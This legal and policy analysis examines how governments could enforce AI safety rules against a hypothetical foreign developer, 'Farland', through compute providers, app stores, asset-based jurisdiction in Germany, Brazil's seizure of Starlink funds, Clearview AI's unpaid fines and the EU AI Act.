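Courts generally let the government freeze money before holding a hearing when a warning would give the owner time to move it. Once the money is frozen, that reason for delay no longer applies. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury had violated an Oregon charity's rights by failing to explain its reasons promptly. But the charity stayed on the sanctions list because the court thought a proper explanation would not have changed the outcome.

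### What Farland can do after losing its provider

A ban on renting to Farland would pressure it to test a model or publish information, but would not directly require it to do either. The threat of a ban works only if complying costs Farland less than going elsewhere. Suppose Farland spends $1 million a month on compute and a provider outside American control charges 20 percent more. Switching would cost an extra $2.4 million a year, not counting the move itself, so Farland would probably rather write a safety framework. If the law instead required it to delay a profitable model for a year, it would probably pay the higher price.

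The federal government can narrow Farland's choices because US controls still apply to chips after they go abroad. Even a foreign provider that has never had an American customer may depend on Nvidia. IAPS cites reports that China could gain remote access, through foreign rental, to compute equal to 670,000 H100s, which would increase its total supply of advanced compute by about 60 percent. But each new restriction also gives foreign providers a reason to buy chips that the American government does not control, and the government's influence will shrink as those chips improve.

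Cutting off compute is most effective before training begins. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer machines than training it did, so Farland could serve its customers from many small data centres. The bureau says its threshold targets computing power that could train or run advanced models, but a provider with a few dozen chips is far below it.

If Farland has published its weights, a cut-off achieves still less. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware or a rented server, and the cloud provider's customer is then a hospital or a software company rather than Farland. The government could order American providers to remove every copy, but the providers would have to inspect customers' files to find them, and many users would have altered or renamed the model. Removing the copies would also put little pressure on Farland, which may earn nothing from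 them. The November rule formally abolished the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the government never enforced.

### Could a state give the orders?

A state can easily reach the intermediaries. Its courts have general jurisdiction over a provider based there, and it can regulate a data centre within its borders much as it regulates any other business. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, keep records, and be able to shut down those customers' machines. SB 53, which California passed the following year, left these duties out.

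New York could attach such a duty to the disclosure statement that large developers must file under the RAISE Act. A provider would check the list of filers before renting out a large cluster and refuse any developer not on it. Santa Monica, California, adopted a similar rule for holiday rentals, forbidding booking websites to process payments for homes not on the city's register. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019). It held that the federal law protecting online services from liability for what their users post did not bar the rule, because the city was regulating transactions rather than the listings.

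Farland could easily avoid a rule limited to data centres in New York by asking the same provider for machines in New Jersey. New York could try to bind the provider wherever its machines were, but this would raise serious problems under the Commerce Clause and the other limits on regulating conduct outside the state. Federal export controls do not have this weakness, because Congress can cover every state at once.

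A rule for app stores would be harder to escape because it would depend on where the customer lives. In 2023, Montana forbade app stores to offer TikTok in the state and set a penalty of $10,000 a day. Federal judge Donald Molloy blocked the law before it took effect, finding in *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023) that it probably violated users' freedom of speech and the Commerce Clause, and that it intruded on federal control of foreign affairs. The legislature had made its concern with China plain in the statute. A law that required a safety framework from all large developers, American and foreign, would avoid much of the foreign-affairs objection. The speech objection would remain, although it is weaker when a developer can end the ban by publishing the framework.

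Even a valid rule might not give the state much influence. In the earlier example, residents accounted for $300,000 of the app-store money. Farland would lose less than that if the store stopped serving them, because some would subscribe through Farland's website. The loss might be enough to make Farland publish a framework it had already written for internal use, but it would not make Farland pay for an independent audit that cost more than the state's customers were worth.

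## How do other countries use local assets against foreign technology companies?

Section 23 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, enacted in 1877, applies to defendants who have no home in the country. It lets a plaintiff sue them for money wherever in Germany they have property. A German court may therefore hear a claim against a foreign company even if the claim has nothing to do with the company's property there, which *Shaffer* forbids an American state to do.

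Delaware's old procedure was milder in one respect, because an owner who did not appear in court could lose only the seized shares. *Personal Jurisdiction Based on the Presence of Property in German Law* (Kuner, 1992) explains that section 23 gives the court full personal jurisdiction. If Farland's $4 million cloud balance were with a provider based in Germany, it could allow a German court to enter a $10 million judgment. The plaintiff would not need to attach the balance first, and Farland could not end the case by spending the money after the suit began.

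For a long time, almost any asset with a market value was enough to establish jurisdiction. One plaintiff with a claim for 10,000 marks relied on four fruit baskets. Under a similar Austrian rule, a plaintiff got jurisdiction over the French skier Jean-Claude Killy because he had left underwear in a hotel room.

### What the court added in 1991

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, narrowed the rule on July 2, 1991. A British plaintiff living outside Germany had taken over a Cypriot construction company's claim about a project in Libya and sued a Turkish bank with offices in Germany. The plaintiff valued the bank's property in Stuttgart at 150,000 marks or more, while the bank valued it at no more than a tenth of that.

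The court refused to hear the case. It held that section 23 requires a sufficient connection between the case and Germany, beyond the defendant's property. The section was meant to help people living in Germany sue debtors abroad, and the judges did not want foreigners using it to bring foreign disputes to German courts. They also rejected the argument that acquiring property in Germany shows an "affinity" with the country. The hospital company SCMS made a similar argument in Delaware, which also failed.

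The German test resembles minimum contacts, but a plaintiff can normally satisfy it just by living in Germany. In 2012 the same court applied it to Standard & Poor's, the American credit rating agency. A German investor had relied on its ratings when he bought Lehman Brothers securities, and lost €30,000 when Lehman collapsed. Ruehl (2013), in *German Federal Supreme Court Rules on Jurisdiction over US Credit Rating Agency*, reports that the agency's assets in Germany consisted of a six-figure annual profit from subscriptions. The court held that those assets and the investor's residence in Germany were enough for jurisdiction.

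Farland's app-store money is also subscription income. An American court would ask how those subscriptions related to the investor's loss and would give little weight to where he lived, as Savchuk found when he sued in Minnesota. A German court would not require that relationship. A German resident who fell down the stairs at Farland's headquarters could return home and sue, provided Farland had more than negligible assets in Germany. The rule spares residents from having to sue abroad, the problem behind footnote 37 of *Shaffer*, but it exposes a foreign company to claims it could hardly have expected to answer in Germany.

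### Why outsiders get less protection in the EU

EU law bars German courts from using section 23 against a defendant based in another EU country. It mostly leaves jurisdiction over defendants from outside the EU to national law, and Primerus (2026), a guide to cross-border disputes, still lists German assets as a possible basis for suing them. Under Brussels Ia, the EU regulation on civil jurisdiction, anyone who lives in Germany may use section 23 against these defendants on the same terms as a German citizen.

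Kuner wrote that courts abroad would rarely recognise a judgment based on section 23. However, other EU countries must generally enforce one. A plaintiff who won a $10 million judgment in Germany based on Farland's cloud balance could collect $4 million there and pursue the rest in France. If an American state's court issued a judgment based on the same balance, the plaintiff could not enforce it in another state, such as Ohio.

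Farland would need to respond carefully to such a suit, because Brussels Ia gives a court jurisdiction over a defendant who appears before it without contesting jurisdiction. Conflict of Laws' *Article 26 Brussels Ia Regulation applies to non-EU defendants* reports that the Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a Canadian trust.

These rules do not give regulators the same advantage. Section 23 covers civil suits, and Brussels Ia excludes administrative matters. An injured user could rely on Farland's German assets to bring a case, but a regulator would need separate powers to fine Farland.

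### Brazil takes Starlink's money

In Brazil, a judge used local assets to collect fines directly. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court had fined X, Elon Musk's social network, for disobeying orders to block accounts accused of spreading false news and hate messages. X had withdrawn its legal representatives from Brazil. On August 28, 2024, Moraes gave Musk 24 hours to name a new representative or have X suspended, according to the Brazilian news site Congresso em Foco.

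The next day, Moraes ordered a freeze on the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's company SpaceX, to cover X's fines. He suspended X on August 30, cutting off about 20 million users. To return, X had to block the user accounts, pay its fines and name a representative (Fortune, 2024). Starlink at first resisted the order to block X on its own network but had backed down by September 4, according to *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* (Carvalho, 2024).

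On September 11, Moraes ordered the banks to transfer 18.35 million reais, about $3.3 million, to the national treasury. Starlink's accounts supplied 11.07 million reais, or 60 percent of the total, and X's supplied the remaining 7.28 million. The banks confirmed the transfers on September 12, and Moraes released the accounts the next day.

That settled the fines imposed so far, but X stayed offline because it still had no representative (Correio Braziliense, 2024). An update to X's app then let Brazilians use the platform again despite the ban. JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024) reports that the court responded by fining X 5 million reais a day, or 10 million for two days. X eventually named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid what it still owed, and Moraes lifted the ban on October 8.

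The freeze produced the money within two weeks. X met the other conditions only later, after its funds were unfrozen but while it was still banned from one of its largest markets. The timing suggests that the ban did more than the seizure to change X's behaviour, although X may also have wanted to avoid another seizure.

Musk objected that he owned only part of SpaceX, according to MercoPress' *De Moraes collects X fines from Starlink accounts* (2024). SpaceX's other owners were therefore helping to pay for X's disobedience. Moraes answered that the two companies formed a "de facto economic group" and were jointly liable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Supreme Court Decision Lifting Blocking of Starlink and X Accounts*. Starlink's Brazilian company asked the court to lift the freeze, but the panel that upheld X's suspension did not discuss it.

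The objection is strong. Moraes had fined X for its own conduct, and a shared owner does not show that Starlink had any part in it. An American creditor who tried this would need much better evidence that the two businesses were really one, as Missouri would need to take Smithfield's property.

### Fining a company with nothing to seize

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected more than 60 billion photos of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Several European authorities have fined it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the British version of that privacy law.

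| Country | Fine | Attempts to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Sought help from the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | Consulate in New York could not deliver the notice |
| France | €20 million (2022), then €5.2 million for not complying | Reportedly also contacted the Federal Trade Commission |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Looked into directors' personal liability and warned Dutch customers |
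| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | Appeal court heard the case in October 2026 |

Clearview's fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (April 2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon, found that the company had not paid any of it. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb said that EU authorities still had no way to enforce the fines.

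Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not begin collecting its fine because the company had no economic activity in Europe. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reports that the Dutch authority could not simply send a bailiff to America or switch off Clearview's servers, which are all outside the EU. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that an Italian data-protection commissioner hoped an American judge might order Clearview to cooperate once the company had received formal notice. That seems unlikely to get the fine paid, since American courts generally do not collect other countries' fines.

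The British dispute over Clearview has not yet reached the question of how to collect a fine. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the UK's Information Commissioner had no power to fine the company, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025. The appeal that followed concerns whether British privacy law covers a foreign company's work for foreign police and security agencies (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). If the Commissioner wins, the regulator will still have to find Clearview assets to collect from.

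European authorities and campaigners have therefore turned to people they can reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview. In Austria, noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

Assets may not be the only reason that X paid and Clearview did not. X had money and millions of users in Brazil, whereas Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, so it has little to lose by ignoring regulators there. Neither resembles a developer that keeps chips in a country but has no users there. Such a company might pay to keep the chips, or it might abandon them. The sample also overrepresents companies that defy regulators, because a company that quietly pays a fine to protect its bank account rarely makes the news.

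Local assets do not guarantee quick payment either. Ireland's data-protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, many of them on technology companies with large operations in Dublin, but has collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal. Brazil moved faster because one judge imposed the fines, froze the money and ordered the transfer.

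### The EU AI Act starts from the market

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based, where it has property or where it trained the model. Offering a model for free can count as placing it on the market if the company does so as part of its business. The strictest duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks, apply to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws.

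A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the European Commission's questions and must resign if the developer breaks the rules. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those that pose the most serious risks.

The representative does not have to pay the developer's fines, and a developer may fail to appoint one. Clearview ignored a similar duty under the GDPR. The Dutch authority counted that as a further violation, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), but it could not collect fines for that violation or the others.

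The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

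If a developer does not pay, courts in EU countries can enforce the Commission's decision against the developer's local property without retrying the case. The Commission could then reach a German cloud balance without needing section 23. If Farland had customers in the EU but no assets there, the Commission would have to rely mostly on the threat of Farland losing those customers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing some systems and models into compliance could cost as much as €400,000. Farland would probably spend that much to keep a profitable European business, but it might leave if its sales there were small.

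The Commission can also put pressure on the companies that connect a developer with its users. An EU ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of people took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach people through their platforms. Those companies have offices and revenue in Europe, even if the app makers do not.

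If Farland kept its 500 chips in Frankfurt but used them only for payroll and offered its model only at home, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply, because Farland would not have placed the model on the EU market. A German resident with an unrelated claim for money could still sue Farland in Frankfurt because the chips are there.
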